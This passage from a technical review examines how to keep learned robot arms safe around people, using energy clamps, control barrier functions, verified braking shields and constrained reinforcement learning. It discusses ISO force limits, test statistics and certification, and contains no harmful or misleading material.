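The stepwise controller completed 60% of its trials, and the path planner completed 89%. Huang and colleagues report that frequent interventions made the stepwise controller hesitate. A clamp can therefore impair a jerky controller's performance even if a smooth controller rarely triggers it.

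### Passive robots can still hurt people

Engineers often use energy tanks to keep a robot passive, meaning it never gives out more energy than it has stored or received. Passivity helps prevent growing vibrations in the robot and whatever it touches, but it does not limit how much energy the robot can store. For example, a 10-kilogram weight on a shelf one metre high is passive, but if it falls, it lands with 98 joules of energy.

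Califano, Logmans and Roozing (2024) demonstrated a similar release with a Panda in *Limiting Kinetic Energy through Control Barrier Functions*. They tied the arm down with a string while a spring-like controller pulled it upwards with 50 newtons, storing about 6.25 joules in the virtual spring. When they released the string, the arm shot upwards and gained about 1.7 joules of kinetic energy, even though this kind of controller is passive. That is more than three times the energy that brings a hand to its transient force limit, though a free hand would absorb only part of the arm's energy.

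An energy tank limits the harm from an impact only if the integrator sets its initial energy from the biomechanical limits. A tank sized only to keep the robot stable could hold many times the energy those limits allow.

### Finding the smallest correction

Scaling a command weakens all of it, including the parts that would do no harm. A control barrier function (CBF) combined with an optimiser can correct only what is necessary. The CBF, written h, is positive while the robot is inside the safe set, zero at its edge and negative outside. To keep the kinetic energy K below a limit K_max, the engineer chooses:

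h = K_max − K

The clamp then requires every command to satisfy:

dh/dt + γ × h ≥ 0, which here means dK/dt ≤ γ × (K_max − K)

The arm may gain energy quickly while its energy is well below the limit, more slowly as it gets closer, and not at all at the limit. The constant γ sets how late the clamp intervenes.

For example, a 2.9-kilogram mass slides in a straight line, with a kinetic energy limit of 0.05 joules and γ = 50 per second. At 0.15 metres per second, its kinetic energy is about 0.033 joules, so it may gain up to 0.87 watts. Power is force times speed, so the largest permitted push is 5.8 newtons. The clamp reduces a 20-newton request to 5.8 newtons and passes a 4-newton request unchanged. At 0.19 metres per second, the mass has reached the limit, and the clamp blocks any further push.

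An arm with seven motors can satisfy the condition with many combinations of torques. The clamp picks the combination u closest to the requested one by solving a quadratic program, an optimisation problem with a squared objective and linear constraints:

minimise |u − u_requested|², subject to dh/dt + γ × h ≥ 0 and the motors' torque limits

Califano and colleagues solved it within each 1-millisecond control cycle. They also proved that when h is based on the arm's total kinetic energy, the correction never adds energy to the arm as a whole. The clamp enforced a 1-joule limit on a movement that otherwise reached 2.3 joules. The shield that Mulkana and colleagues used for their screw handovers works on the same principle.

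### Counting only the motion towards the hand

Much of an arm's kinetic energy may be irrelevant to the contact that concerns the integrator. In *Safe and Effective Physical Human-Robot Interaction via Directional Kinetic Energy Limitation*, Zanella, Roozing and Califano (2026) built a clamp that limits only the energy of motion towards the expected contact.

The total kinetic energy of the arm is:

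K = ½ × q̇ᵀ M q̇

where q̇ lists the joint speeds and M describes how the arm's mass resists joint movement. For the directional energy, the team chose a direction d pointing from the tool towards the hand. The speed of the tool along d is v_d, and m_d is the arm's effective mass in that direction, calculated with Khatib's formula. The directional energy is:

K_d = ½ × m_d × max(v_d, 0)²

The barrier is h = K_max − K_d, and the clamp solves the same quadratic program as before. When the tool moves away from the hand, K_d is zero and the clamp does not change the command. K_d is never larger than K, so the directional limit permits every motion that the total limit permits, and some that the total limit forbids.

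The team tested both versions on a Panda that reached mainly forwards, with d pointing forwards and a limit of 0.05 joules. If the arm delivered that much energy to a trapped hand with the stiffness ISO specifies, the force would peak at about 87 newtons, well below the quasi-static limit of 140 newtons.

| Clamp | Peak tool speed (m/s) | Peak total energy (J) | Peak energy towards the contact (J) |
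|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.61 | 1.88 | 0.24 |
| Directional energy | 0.56 | 1.56 | about 0.05 |
| Total energy | 0.14 | about 0.05 | below 0.01 |

The total-energy clamp left over 80% of the directional allowance unused, while the directional clamp let the arm move four times as fast.

In these tests, Zanella and colleagues used a conventional spring-like controller instead of a learned one because its behaviour is easy to interpret. They argue that the clamp would work the same way with a learned controller, because it needs only the requested torques. This argument is convincing for the energy limit, but the hesitant maze controller suggests that a learned controller might not still do its job while a clamp alters its commands.

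The fourfold gain may also overstate how quickly the arm reaches the hand, because the speeds in the table combine motion in all directions. Energy rises with the square of speed, so if the effective mass stayed roughly the same, reducing the energy towards the contact from 0.24 to 0.05 joules would reduce the speed in that direction to at most 0.28 metres per second. To reach 0.56 overall, the tool must then also have been moving sideways or vertically at almost 0.5 metres per second. A person standing beside its path would face an arm with up to 1.56 joules of kinetic energy, about 30 times the limit that protects the hand.

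Further tests showed that the clamp's effect depends heavily on the direction it protects. When it protected a sideways direction during the same forward reach, it hardly intervened, and the arm reached 0.57 metres per second. In another test, the arm traced a circle with a radius of 17 centimetres every two seconds. The clamp limited the arm's forward motion and left its retreat almost unchanged. The sideways motion also changed because the arm fell behind its moving target, which shows that the smallest correction in torque can still alter the arm's path.

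### What the guarantee assumes

The proof behind these clamps guarantees that an arm that starts within the limit stays within it. It makes several assumptions:

- **An accurate model.** If the model gives the arm only four-fifths of its true effective mass, the arm can have 25% more energy than the limit.
- **Enough torque.** The motors must be able to brake as hard as the condition demands, and do so at once.
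- **A feasible program.** Some combination of torques must satisfy every constraint. This becomes harder when the clamp has to protect several body parts at the same time.
- **A short control cycle.** The proof treats time as continuous, while the Panda received a new command every millisecond.
- **A known contact direction.** The directional clamp protects the hand only if d points towards it.

The assumption that the motors deliver the requested torque immediately was the first to fail in the hardware tests. When Califano and colleagues released the string with the clamp on and γ set to 50, the arm briefly exceeded its energy limit, which they attribute to the motors' limited ability to follow rapid changes in torque. With lower values of γ, the clamp braked earlier and the arm stayed well within the limit.

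Lowering γ has a cost when someone pushes the arm. If the clamp does not account for a steady push that adds power P, the energy settles above the limit by:

K − K_max = P / γ

A 5-watt push takes the robot 0.1 joules over its energy limit with γ = 50, and 1 joule over with γ = 5. Including an estimate of the push in the calculation reduces the excess. When someone pushed the Panda by hand, though, the estimate was poor enough that the arm still briefly exceeded its 0.3-joule limit.

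An error in the assumed contact direction, d, would probably do more harm than slow motors. Zanella and colleagues fixed d in advance, but in a factory, hands move and several people may be within reach. Suppose the arm heads straight for a hand while d points 60 degrees to one side. The clamp then counts only half the arm's speed and, for the same effective mass, a quarter of its energy. The arm could therefore meet the constraint exactly and still hit the hand with four times the permitted energy. The team recommends limiting the total energy when the direction is unknown.

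Contact can also undermine the safety proof. Zhang and colleagues point out that an arm's equations of motion change abruptly as it goes from free motion to impact, sticking and sliding. A single barrier function often fails across these changes, so engineers may need a separate one for each kind of contact.

Clamps on larger learned controllers still leave many failures. *CarryOn* (2026) describes a shield that checks the geometry of a scene and corrects the motions of vision-language-action models. On a benchmark for avoiding obstacles and hands, safety violations still occurred in 17.2% of episodes with one model and 26.1% with another. With a rival method, VLSA, the rates were 42.0% and 44.8%. In tests where researchers put an obstacle in front of a real arm, the arm avoided contact in all 20 trials with the shield and in none of 20 without it. That is encouraging, but 20 successes in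 a row are compatible with a failure rate of one in seven.

### Keeping a verified stop ready

Instead of correcting torques, a shield can check a short plan before the arm carries it out. Thumm, Balletshofer and colleagues (2024), in *A General Safety Framework for Autonomous Manipulation in Human Environments*, developed one called SARA shield. It treats the learned controller's output as a goal and repeats the same procedure in every control cycle:

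1. It plans one step towards the goal, followed by a braking manoeuvre along the same path.
2. It calculates every place that the arm and each part of the worker's body could reach before the arm has stopped.
3. If contact is impossible, or the arm's energy would be low enough wherever contact is possible, the arm takes the step.
4. Otherwise, the arm carries out the last braking manoeuvre that passed the check.

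The arm starts at rest, which is safe, and takes a new step only if it has a verified way to stop afterward. It therefore always has a safe option, whatever the learned controller requests.

The energy limit depends on the body part, the shape of the tool and whether the arm could trap that body part. The shield rules out trapping if the gap between the arm and the nearest surface is wider than the body part, or if every point on that section of the arm is moving away from the surface. For a hand and a sharp edge, the limit is 0.375 joules if the hand is free and 0.02 joules if it could be trapped.

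Some of the other limits are less convincing. They allow a free hand to receive 2.0 joules from a wedge-shaped tool but only 0.49 joules from a blunt one. The wedge limit comes from skin-damage experiments that used animal tissue in place of human tissue, while the blunt limit comes from ISO. An integrator who wants to prevent pain as well as cuts should use the lower of the two.

To measure how much each method slows the robot, the team recorded six people doing five tabletop tasks, such as stacking blocks and driving screws, and then simulated a robot arm working beside them. The table shows how much of its path the arm, fitted with a blunt tool, completed with each method compared with an arm that had no safety layer.

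| Method | Path completed |
|---|---|
| Stop while anyone is within 1.17 m of the robot's base | 6.8% |
| Never exceed 0.25 m/s | 38.5% |
| Stop at the last moment before a possible contact | 59.2% |
| Slow to 0.25 m/s while anyone is within 0.73 m | 64.5% |
| SARA shield, treating every contact as trapped | 82.3% |
| Limit speed by effective mass, assuming people stand still | 83.4% |
| SARA shield | 92.6% |

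Distinguishing free contacts from trapped ones raised the shield's result by about ten percentage points, and allowing contact at a safe energy raised it more. *Human-Robot Gym* (2023) includes an older version of the shield in its simulated training tasks. In that version, the contact mode slows the arm to 5 millimetres per second before it can touch anyone.

Thumm and colleagues also measured contact forces on a real Schunk arm, using four tool shapes and the stiffness of five body parts. No force exceeded its limit. For these tests they entered the body part's position manually, so the results support the energy calculation and the braking, but not the tracking of people.

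The tracking is the part most likely to fail in a factory. The guarantee requires measuring the worker's position to within a known error and delay, which the team did with motion capture. The guarantee also assumes that no body part approaches faster than 1.6 metres per second, that the map includes every surface that could trap someone, and that people do not actively move into a harmful contact. A worker who grabs at a falling part could exceed that speed and move into a harmful contact.

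### Pressing after the impact

Limiting the energy before an impact does not limit how hard the arm presses afterwards. Once the arm has stopped against a trapped hand, its speed and kinetic energy are zero, and so is the power, which is force times speed. An energy clamp then no longer restricts the arm, even though the servo keeps pushing towards a target position beyond the skin.

Zanella and colleagues observed this when their Panda pressed against a soft object with a directional limit of 0.25 joules. The clamp reduced the peak force from 13.4 to 10.3 newtons, but a force of about 9 newtons remained either way. The team ran only one trial with the clamp and one without, and estimated the forces from the arm's joint sensors, so the 23% reduction is only suggestive. The peaks were also low largely because the object was soft. On a trapped hand with the stiffness given by ISO, 0.25 joules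 would produce about 194 newtons.

A servo with a stiffness of 200 newtons per metre presses with 9 newtons when its target is 4.5 centimetres beyond the surface. That force is harmless to nearly everyone, but it results from the servo's stiffness and the distance to its target, not from the clamp. With a stiffness of 2,000 newtons per metre, the same target would produce 90 newtons.

An energy clamp therefore needs a force limit that works even when the arm is stationary. The shrinking cap in *SHaRe-RL* provides one for contacts that the wrist sensor can measure, and joint torque limits can cover the rest of the arm.

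The robot also needs a way to release a person it has trapped. Saqib, Andrade Chavez and Charbonneau (2026) point out in *Adaptive PD Gains for Energy-Conscious Control in Physical Human-Robot Interaction* that a person trapped against a wall may be unable to escape even after the robot has stopped. Their controller adds the energy stored in the servo's virtual spring to the kinetic energy. As the total approaches its limit, the controller softens the servo so that the person can push the arm away. If the push makes the arm move too fast, the controller adds damping. They tested it on TALOS, a humanoid robot.

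Limiting the stored energy does not determine the force, because the force also depends on stiffness. A virtual spring holding 0.25 joules pushes with 10 newtons at a stiffness of 200 newtons per metre, but with 32 newtons at 2,000. Lowering the servo's stiffness helps a trapped person get free, but the integrator still has to set a force limit.

Retracting the arm relieves the pressure without any effort from the person. The reaction has to be quick. Thumm and colleagues added a force sensor that triggers a reaction within 100 milliseconds, well inside the half-second ISO allows for the transient phase. The retreat needs its own speed or energy limit, because a directional clamp doesn't limit motion away from the hand and somebody may be standing behind the arm.

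### From research code to a safety function

A mathematical proof shows that the arm stays within its limit if the computer applies the rule correctly and the assumptions hold. It does not cover equipment faults, such as a loose cable or a frozen camera, which can leave a person unprotected even if the proof is correct. The performance level addresses those faults.

Thumm and colleagues call their shield "certifiable" because it accounts for delays and uses formal methods. To get it certified, a manufacturer would also have to track people with safety-rated sensors, detect hardware faults and have an inspection body assess the whole chain. A CBF clamp would need a protected model of the arm and its payload, a solver that always finishes in time and a safety-rated stop for when the optimization problem has no solution.

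Some products for fenceless working have earned safety certification. Vision Systems Design's *Sensory Robotics Launches UL-Certified 3D Virtual Robot Safety System* reports that Sensory Robotics' SR-1 has reached PL d, Category 3, with 1.73 × 10⁻⁷ dangerous failures per hour, or about one in 660 years. The MR-1, a fenceless industrial arm, is certified to ISO 10218-1 and ISO 13849-1, according to Robotics 24/7's *Mantis Robotics achieves safety certification for fenceless, high-speed industrial robot*. Because both products replace fences, they are better evidence that a system can protect people at a distance than that a clamp on contact energy can earn a safety rating.

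The closest commercial equivalent to the research clamps is software from 3Laws, which sells safety filters based on control theory. Robotics Press's company profile *3Laws Robotics* says that the firm describes its software as certifiable, not certified, and that no customer has publicly obtained a certificate that cites the software in its safety case.

Under DGUV's rule, the integrator cannot rely on such a clamp during force measurements until the clamp is rated. Even the directional clamp therefore cannot justify a higher rated speed limit, although it can make contacts gentler.

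## Putting the limits in the training objective

An integrator can have the controller trained to stay within the limits instead of relying on a clamp to correct it. This can make the robot gentler and reduce the number of corrections, but it only makes harmful commands rarer and does not eliminate them.

### A price or a budget

A penalty can put a price on force just as it can on speed. With ISO's 280-newton limit for a free hand, the score for a handover with peak force F is:

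score = task reward − λ × max(0, F − 280)

Suppose the controller can approach the hand in two ways. The gentle approach always touches the palm with 10 newtons. The fast approach does the same in 99 handovers out of 100 but strikes with 400 newtons in the remaining one, and it earns 2 extra points per handover for saving time. Its average penalty is 1.2 × λ, because it exceeds the limit by 120 newtons once in 100 handovers. With λ = 1, the fast approach scores 0.8 points more than the gentle one, so training favours it. With λ = 2, it scores 0.4 points less. The number of hard blows the trained controller will deliver therefore can't be predicted from λ alone, because it also depends on the reward for saving time.

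Constrained reinforcement learning replaces the price with a budget. The trainer assigns a cost c to unsafe events and limits the average total cost to d:

maximise E[Σ γᵗ rₜ] subject to E[Σ γᵗ cₜ] ≤ d

Here E is the average over many runs, rₜ and cₜ are the reward and cost at step t, and γ is a number just below 1 that gives later steps less weight. The survey *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (2026) describes a version with a separate budget for each kind of cost. A trainer could then allow the robot a few bumps against furniture but almost none against people.

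Many algorithms handle the budget with a Lagrange multiplier, a penalty weight that changes during training. *SafeDojo* (2026), which describes a training method for vision-language-action models, updates the multiplier like this:

λ ← max(0, λ + 0.05 × (average cost − d))

With a budget of d = 0.2, a batch of runs with an average cost of 0.5 raises λ by 0.015, and a batch with an average cost of 0.1 lowers it by 0.005. The trainer no longer has to tune λ by hand, but the budget still limits only the average cost across runs.

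In the handover example, suppose the budget allows an average excess of 2 newtons per handover. The fast approach complies because its average excess is 1.2 newtons. Its average force is only 13.9 newtons, but at one handover a minute it would hit a worker's hand with 400 newtons about five times in an eight-hour shift. If the trainer cuts the budget to 0.5 newtons, the controller can still comply by using the fast approach in four out of ten handovers, which would cause about two such hits per shift.

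In theory, a budget of zero forbids every blow. But the average excess can never be negative, so λ would rise whenever a batch contained a blow and would never fall. The controller might eventually become too cautious to touch the hand at all. The trainer must also estimate the average from a limited number of runs, so a blow that happens once in a million handovers may never appear in them.

*VLSA* (2025) makes a similar objection, that reinforcement learning alone typically treats safety as a soft objective.

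### How ContactRL learned a gentle touch

Mulkana and colleagues used a method they call ContactRL for their screw handovers. They trained the controller in simulation, with a flat 0.5-kilogram plate as the hand. The hand's position changed from run to run, and the arm had 150 steps to reach it.

The reward had four parts. The controller earned 500 points for reaching the object and, until then, lost a little for the object's distance from the hand. A force term rewarded gentle contact, a smoothness term discouraged sudden changes of motion, and a proximity term encouraged large steps far from the hand and small ones close to it. The team compared five versions of the reward over 1,000 simulated runs. The table shows the three versions for which they reported how often the force exceeded 50 newtons.

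| Reward | Weight on force | Runs above 50 N |
|---|---|---|
| Reaching only | 0 | 52% |
| Reaching and force | 1 | 13% |
| All four parts | 2 | 0.2% |

Adding the force term cut violations by three-quarters without slowing the arm. Doubling only the weight on force made the arm overly cautious. With the smoothness term added, the arm still approached too abruptly until the team also added the proximity term. The final drop to 0.2% therefore came from combining a higher weight on force with two terms that do not measure force.

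The 50-newton threshold has less influence on the reward than it seems to. The force term equals 50 − F both above and below the threshold, so going from 49 to 51 newtons costs exactly as much as going from 9 to 11. If we ignore the smaller terms, a contact in the final version scores:

500 + 2 × (50 − F)

A touch of 10 newtons scores 580 points, and the score stays positive up to 300 newtons. A run in which the arm never reaches the hand scores below zero. The scoring therefore favors a gentle touch when the controller can manage one, but when it can't, a blow of almost 300 newtons still scores better than staying away, even though ISO allows less force than that even for a hand that is free to move.

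Mulkana and colleagues compared ContactRL with two constrained methods. Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO) restricts each training update so that the expected cost should stay within the budget. SAC-Lagrangian adds a Lagrange multiplier to soft actor-critic (SAC), the algorithm ContactRL uses.

| Method | Successful runs | Force on hand, mean ± spread (N) | Violations | Reported violation rate |
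|---|---|---|---|---|
| ContactRL | 87.17% | 9.90 ± 14.70 | 1 | 0.20% |
| CPO | 33.33% | 6.09 ± 44.02 | 7 | 2.41% |
| SAC-Lagrangian | 55.60% | 14.77 ± 29.55 | 1 | 0.20% |

Mean force can be misleading. CPO had the lowest mean force of the three but the most violations, and its spread was seven times its mean, which suggests that a few of its blows were very hard.

ContactRL was clearly better at the task, and its motion was about four times as smooth as SAC-Lagrangian's. But each had one violation, so ContactRL was no safer. The comparison may overstate ContactRL's advantage, because the team tried five versions of its reward and describes no similar search for the other two methods.

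The violation counts do not match the rates. One violation in 1,000 runs is 0.1%, not 0.2%, and seven are 0.7%, not 2.41%. Counting only successful runs would give about 2.1% for CPO and 0.2% for SAC-Lagrangian, but still only 0.1% for ContactRL. The discrepancy hardly affects the conclusion, because one violation in 1,000 runs is compatible with a true rate of up to about 0.5%.

### Does the clamp guarantee 50 newtons?

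When the team randomly varied the controller's actions in simulation, the arm oscillated slightly and sometimes jolted late in its approach. They concluded that the controller alone could not guarantee safety, so on the real robot they smoothed the controller's commands and added the energy clamp, which they say guarantees that the force on the hand never exceeds 50 newtons.

ISO's hand model does not support that guarantee. The clamp's 0.30 joules and 0.93 kilograms allow about 0.80 metres per second. With ISO's mass of 0.6 kilograms and stiffness of 75 newtons per millimetre for a free hand, this gives:

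- reduced mass: 0.93 × 0.6 / (0.93 + 0.6) ≈ 0.36 kg
- peak force: 0.80 × √(75,000 × 0.36) ≈ 130 N

This calculation is not in the ContactRL paper and combines only the paper's clamp settings and ISO's figures for the hand. If the hand is trapped on a bench, the same energy produces a force of about 210 newtons. To keep the force on a free hand below 50 newtons, the clamp would have to limit the arm to about 0.30 metres per second, or 0.04 joules.

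Mulkana and colleagues argue that limiting energy also limits force, because force depends on how quickly momentum changes. This is true only for a given stiffness, since the same energy produces a higher force in a stiffer hand. They chose the 0.30-joule limit empirically and give no stiffness. The clamp is still useful, because 130 newtons is well below ISO's 280-newton limit for a free hand.

The assumed mass of 0.93 kilograms is a bigger worry, because that is roughly the weight of the gripper alone. If the arm's effective mass were 3 kilograms, a blow at the same speed would reach about 155 newtons on a free hand and 380 on a trapped one.

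The simulation may also have understated the forces. It appears to advance in steps of a sixtieth of a second, or about 17 milliseconds, whereas the force on a free hand peaks after about 4 milliseconds. Rigid-body simulators commonly average the force of an impact over a whole step, which would reduce the 130-newton blow to between 18 and 35 newtons, depending on the rebound. A controller could therefore stay below 50 newtons in simulation but exceed that on a real hand.

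The forces in the real handovers were nevertheless low. Each of the 12 participants handed over five objects in two hand positions, three times each. Most peak forces were below 3 newtons, and 95% were below 7. In ISO's model, even a 10-newton peak corresponds to a speed of only 0.06 metres per second. The clamp allows 0.80, so it cannot explain the low forces. The controller's slow approach and the participants' care are more likely explanations.

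The participants knew to be cautious, and some moved their hands slightly to complete the handover. This probably helped, because in a separate test of 30 reaching movements, the arm missed its target by more than a centimetre half the time. A worker looking away would not move their hands to help.

The force sensor in the robot's wrist took a reading every 4 milliseconds, while DGUV asks for at least one every millisecond. A short peak could have fallen between two readings. Even if the true peaks were twice as high as measured, they would still be far below ISO's limits.

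### What 360 gentle handovers can prove

If each handover has the same probability p of exceeding a limit, the chance of no violations in 360 handovers is (1 − p)³⁶⁰. This falls to 5% when p is 0.83%. The trials therefore support an upper bound of about 0.8% per handover, with 95% confidence. In a shift of 480 handovers, a robot at that bound would exceed the limit about four times.

The calculation assumes that the handovers are independent, but each participant did 30 of them. If violations depend mainly on how a person holds out their hand, the relevant sample is 12 people, and the upper bound becomes 22% of people. The degrees of freedom in the team's statistical tests of object and hand position suggest that those tests cover only eight of the participants.

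Demonstrating a much lower violation rate takes far more testing. If violations occur at a constant rate r per hour, the chance of seeing none in T hours is e^(−rT), which falls to 5% when T is about 3 / r. Showing with 95% confidence that the rate is below 10⁻⁶ per hour therefore takes about 3 million hours without a violation, which is 342 years for one robot or more than three years for 100 robots running continuously. A single violation would raise the requirement to about 4.7 million hours. The controller would also have to stay the same throughout the test.

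Simulation can produce millions of hours of robot operation much faster than physical testing can. But it can only show how often the controller hits a simulated hand too hard, and rare violations are likely to depend on details that the simulation leaves out.

A violation rate of 10⁻⁶ per hour for a trained network measures something different from the failure rate of 10⁻⁶ per hour at the upper end of PL d. Electronic parts fail more or less at random, and engineers can estimate how often from data on the components, the number of channels and the quality of the automatic tests. A network's violation rate depends on how often it meets situations it handles badly, and this can change overnight if the factory buys new gloves or moves a lamp. Adding an identical second network does not help, because both would make the same mistake.

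The consequences of failure also differ. A failed safety function hurts nobody until the robot also exceeds a limit, but an unclamped controller fails by making the robot hit too hard. A controller's measured violation rate therefore cannot simply replace a safety function's failure rate, even if the numbers are equal.

### Larger models trained with constraints

ContactRL's controller takes only nine numbers as input. *SafeVLA* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) applied constrained training to a more complex controller, a vision-language-action model for a household robot with an arm. The model trained in simulated homes and received a cost of 1 for each violation, such as hitting an obstacle outside its view, knocking over fragile objects or touching a hot stove. Each cell in the table gives the share of tasks the robot completed, followed by its average cost per run.

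| Task | Task reward only | Fixed penalty | Lagrange multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find an object | 82.2%, 12.4 | 75.0%, 4.8 | 86.5%, 1.9 |
| Pick up an object | 91.2%, 7.1 | 91.8%, 7.5 | 92.8%, 0.4 |
| Find and fetch an object | 60.5%, 43.4 | 45.0%, 18.2 | 63.7%, 8.1 |

The multiplier reduced the total cost by 83.58% compared with training on the task alone, and the robot completed slightly more tasks. The fixed penalty was much less effective. It made the robot worse at two of the tasks and no safer at the third.

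As well as lowering the average cost, constrained training cut the cost of the worst runs to a thirty-fifth of its previous level. When the team gave the robot impossible tasks, the average cost was 2.2, compared with 71.7 for the model trained on the task alone. Constrained training can therefore reduce rare, severe failures, although its formula does not require this.

The team set the budget at 20% of the cost that the model reached without safety training, not at a level tied to injury. With this budget, the robot still committed about eight violations per fetching task.

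In *ShieldVLA*, Tayal and Nambi (2026) used the smallest safety margin in a run instead of the average. If the margins are 8, 5, −2 and 6 centimetres, the average is 4.25 even though the −2 is a violation. Tayal and Nambi trained a second network to estimate the smallest margin the robot would have if it acted as safely as possible from then on. The controller trained only on the task where this estimate was safely positive, and only on getting back to safety everywhere else.

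In a simulated test, a Panda-like arm had to reach past an obstacle. The average cost was 45.0 without safety training, 13.4 with SafeVLA and 3.5 with ShieldVLA, and the arm completed the task without any violation in 10%, 34% and 45% of runs, respectively. Tayal and Nambi report an average cost reduction of 57% over SafeVLA across five environments, but their listed results give 47% to 55%, depending on the averaging method. The cost stayed above zero in every environment. The second network can misjudge a margin, and the robot runs without a clamp to catch the error.

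*SafeDojo* avoids real collisions during training by using a model that predicts video of what would happen next. On a simulated benchmark, a Panda arm trained this way completed 64.5% of tasks. It completed only 53.25% without touching an obstacle, compared with 45% for SafeVLA. The predicted cost at the end of training was 0.101, about half the budget of 0.2, but about one in six completed tasks involved a collision. *SafeDojo* acknowledges that meeting the budget in training does not show that the robot will meet the constraint in use.

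None of these three models was trained on contact force. The cost function in *SafeDojo*, for example, depends only on whether the robot touches an obstacle, so a light brush counts the same as a heavy blow. This suits a robot that should avoid contact altogether, but it doesn't train a handover robot to touch gently.

### New conditions and new versions

A controller trained to be safe in one setting can be less safe in another. When Zhang and colleagues changed the colours in SafeVLA's simulated homes, its safety-violation score for picking up objects rose from 0.37 to 1.82. The robot still completed almost as many tasks, so a factory that monitored only completed tasks would hardly notice the change. Tayal and Nambi found that ShieldVLA coped better on average, but changing colour and lighting together still raised its violation score in one navigation task from 6.9 to 10.7.

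Training on more varied conditions should help, but the most useful examples are scarce. In their survey of contact-rich tasks, Zhang and colleagues identify a shortage of detailed data on failed contacts and near misses. A model could learn from such data where gentle contact becomes harmful, but collecting it on people is difficult.

Retraining raises a similar problem even if the workplace stays the same. In one *SafeDojo* test, changing the initial penalty weight from 0.2 to 0.6 cut the share of tasks completed without contact from 58% to 26%. Changing only the random seed usually matters less. ShieldVLA's safety cost in the arm task varied by about a fifth across three seeds. Either way, the retrained controller is a new one, so the hours its predecessor ran without a violation cannot simply count towards the 3 million.

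### Training with the clamp switched on

A controller trained without a clamp may perform badly when an integrator adds one. *SafeDojo* tests the filter from *VLSA*, which corrects a model's actions at run time. Adding the filter reduced the share of completed tasks that involved a collision from 25% to 12%, but it also reduced the share of tasks completed from 52% to 32%. *Interleaved Projected Gradient Descent for Safe Imitation Learning* (2026) gives a likely explanation. If a controller often outputs unsafe actions, the filter intervenes constantly, and the robot can drift far from the motion it learned.

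One remedy is to leave the clamp on during training, so that the controller experiences the corrected motion. *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2022) compares three ways of doing this. Suppose the speed limit is 0.25 metres per second and the controller requests 0.40:

- **Replacement** substitutes an action already known to be safe, such as braking.
- **Projection** substitutes the nearest safe action, here 0.25 metres per second.
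- **Masking** removes the unsafe options beforehand, so that the controller can choose only speeds up to 0.25.

The paper recommends replacement over projection for continuous motions, because replacement was easier to implement and intervened less often. Mulkana and colleagues warn that replacing actions can make a robot jerky, which is a drawback for an arm near a person's hand. Masking works well when the controller chooses from a short list of actions, but it is harder with continuous motions because no efficient general method exists for safe regions with complicated shapes.

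Projection can also hide mistakes from the learning algorithm. Requests for 0.40 and 4.0 metres per second both become 0.25, so the robot makes the same movement and earns the same reward, and training does not favour the smaller error. Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues (2025) call this action aliasing in *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection*. They found that it does more harm when the clamp is part of the network than when it is part of the environment. If the clamp is the network's last layer, a small change in an excessive request does not change the output, so the algorithm gets no signal about which way to correct the request.

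The usual remedy is a penalty on the correction:

score = reward − α × |requested action − corrected action|²

With α = 1, the penalty is 0.0225 points for requesting 0.40 metres per second and about 14 points for requesting 4.0. Markgraf and colleagues found that, with suitable penalties, a clamp inside the network can match or outperform one in the environment.

In *Safety Filtering While Training* (2024), Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig measured how strongly a controller comes to rely on its safety filter. They trained a simulated drone to fly a figure of eight, with and without a filter that kept it within limits on position, speed and tilt. When training with the filter, they also started every run from a state in which the filter could keep the drone safe. The highest possible score was 250.

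| Training | Score with filter | Score without filter | Unsafe steps in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filter or penalty | 200 | 222 | 83% |
| Filter on, α = 0.1 | 213 | 11 | 0.2% |
| Filter on, α = 1 | 214 | 31 | 0.2% |
| Filter on, α = 10 | 211 | 211 | 0.2% |
| Filter on, α = 100 | 202 | 202 | 0.2% |

A controller trained with a small penalty scored well while the filter corrected its requests but could barely fly without it. With α = 10, the average score was the same either way, but the spread rose from 14 points with the filter to 50 without it, so some flights must have gone badly. Without the filter, every controller sometimes broke the limits, although a higher penalty made this rarer.

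Training with the filter on improved performance by about 7% over ordinary training when both drones flew with the filter. On a real drone, the gain was 20%. Most of that gain did not require the filter, since a controller trained without it, but with a penalty for breaking the limits, came within 2% of the best result. Each controller made only five real flights, so this small difference means little.

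*Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) gives a proof that a filter need not reduce the performance a controller can eventually reach, but the result applies in the limit of long training. In practice, a controller may still learn to work poorly with its filter. For example, the maze controller that Huang and colleagues tested was hesitant even though it had trained with its energy tank switched on.

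Most vision-language-action models learn by imitating recorded demonstrations, so they have no trial-and-error phase in which a clamp could affect what they learn. For these models, *Interleaved Projected Gradient Descent for Safe Imitation Learning* proposes computing how a filter would correct the controller's actions and training the controller towards the corrected versions. The method alternates these safety steps with ordinary training on the task, which avoids having to combine the two goals into one weighted score.

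The drone results suggest that, before clamping a controller's output, an integrator should ask how the supplier trained it. A controller trained with a clamp and little or no penalty for corrections may produce more extreme commands, before clamping, than one trained without a clamp. If the clamp then failed, the rated safety function might have to stop the arm repeatedly. Testing the controller with the clamp off and nobody within reach would reveal this dependence.

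## How standards and law treat the two designs

A clamp and a limit in the objective can make a robot equally gentle, but only the clamp is small enough for a safety assessor to check completely. Machine safety standards and laws rarely mention either design, yet they treat the two differently because many of their rules depend on whether a learned component performs a safety function.

### The certification argument

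Suppose an integrator claims that an arm never moves faster than 0.25 metres per second near a worker. If a clamp enforces the limit, the argument for accepting the claim has four premises:

1. The claim holds as long as the clamp, the speed sensors and the brakes work and nobody changes the stored limit.
2. Engineers built these few parts to a written specification, so an assessor can examine all of them.
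3. The parts work the same way whatever the controller requests.
4. Retraining changes the controller but not these parts.

An assessor can therefore establish the claim without examining the controller, and the result still stands after retraining.

If the limit exists only in the training objective, the premises are different:

1. The claim holds only if the trained network never requests more than 0.25 metres per second, for any input it will ever receive.
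2. No separate part of the network contains the limit, so the claim depends on the whole network.
3. Nobody can test every input, so the assessor has only a sample.
4. Retraining can change the network's response to any input.

Here an assessor can estimate how often the arm will exceed the limit but cannot show that it never will. The estimate applies only to the version the assessor tested.

The clamp's rule is so short that an assessor can prove by hand that it lets no valid request exceed the limit. An easily missed case is the invalid value "not a number", which a fault in the network's arithmetic can produce. Checking whether this value is greater than 0.25 returns "no", so a carelessly written clamp would pass it to the motors. An assessor can find this flaw in a few lines of code, but a comparable flaw in a network with millions of weights could easily go unnoticed.

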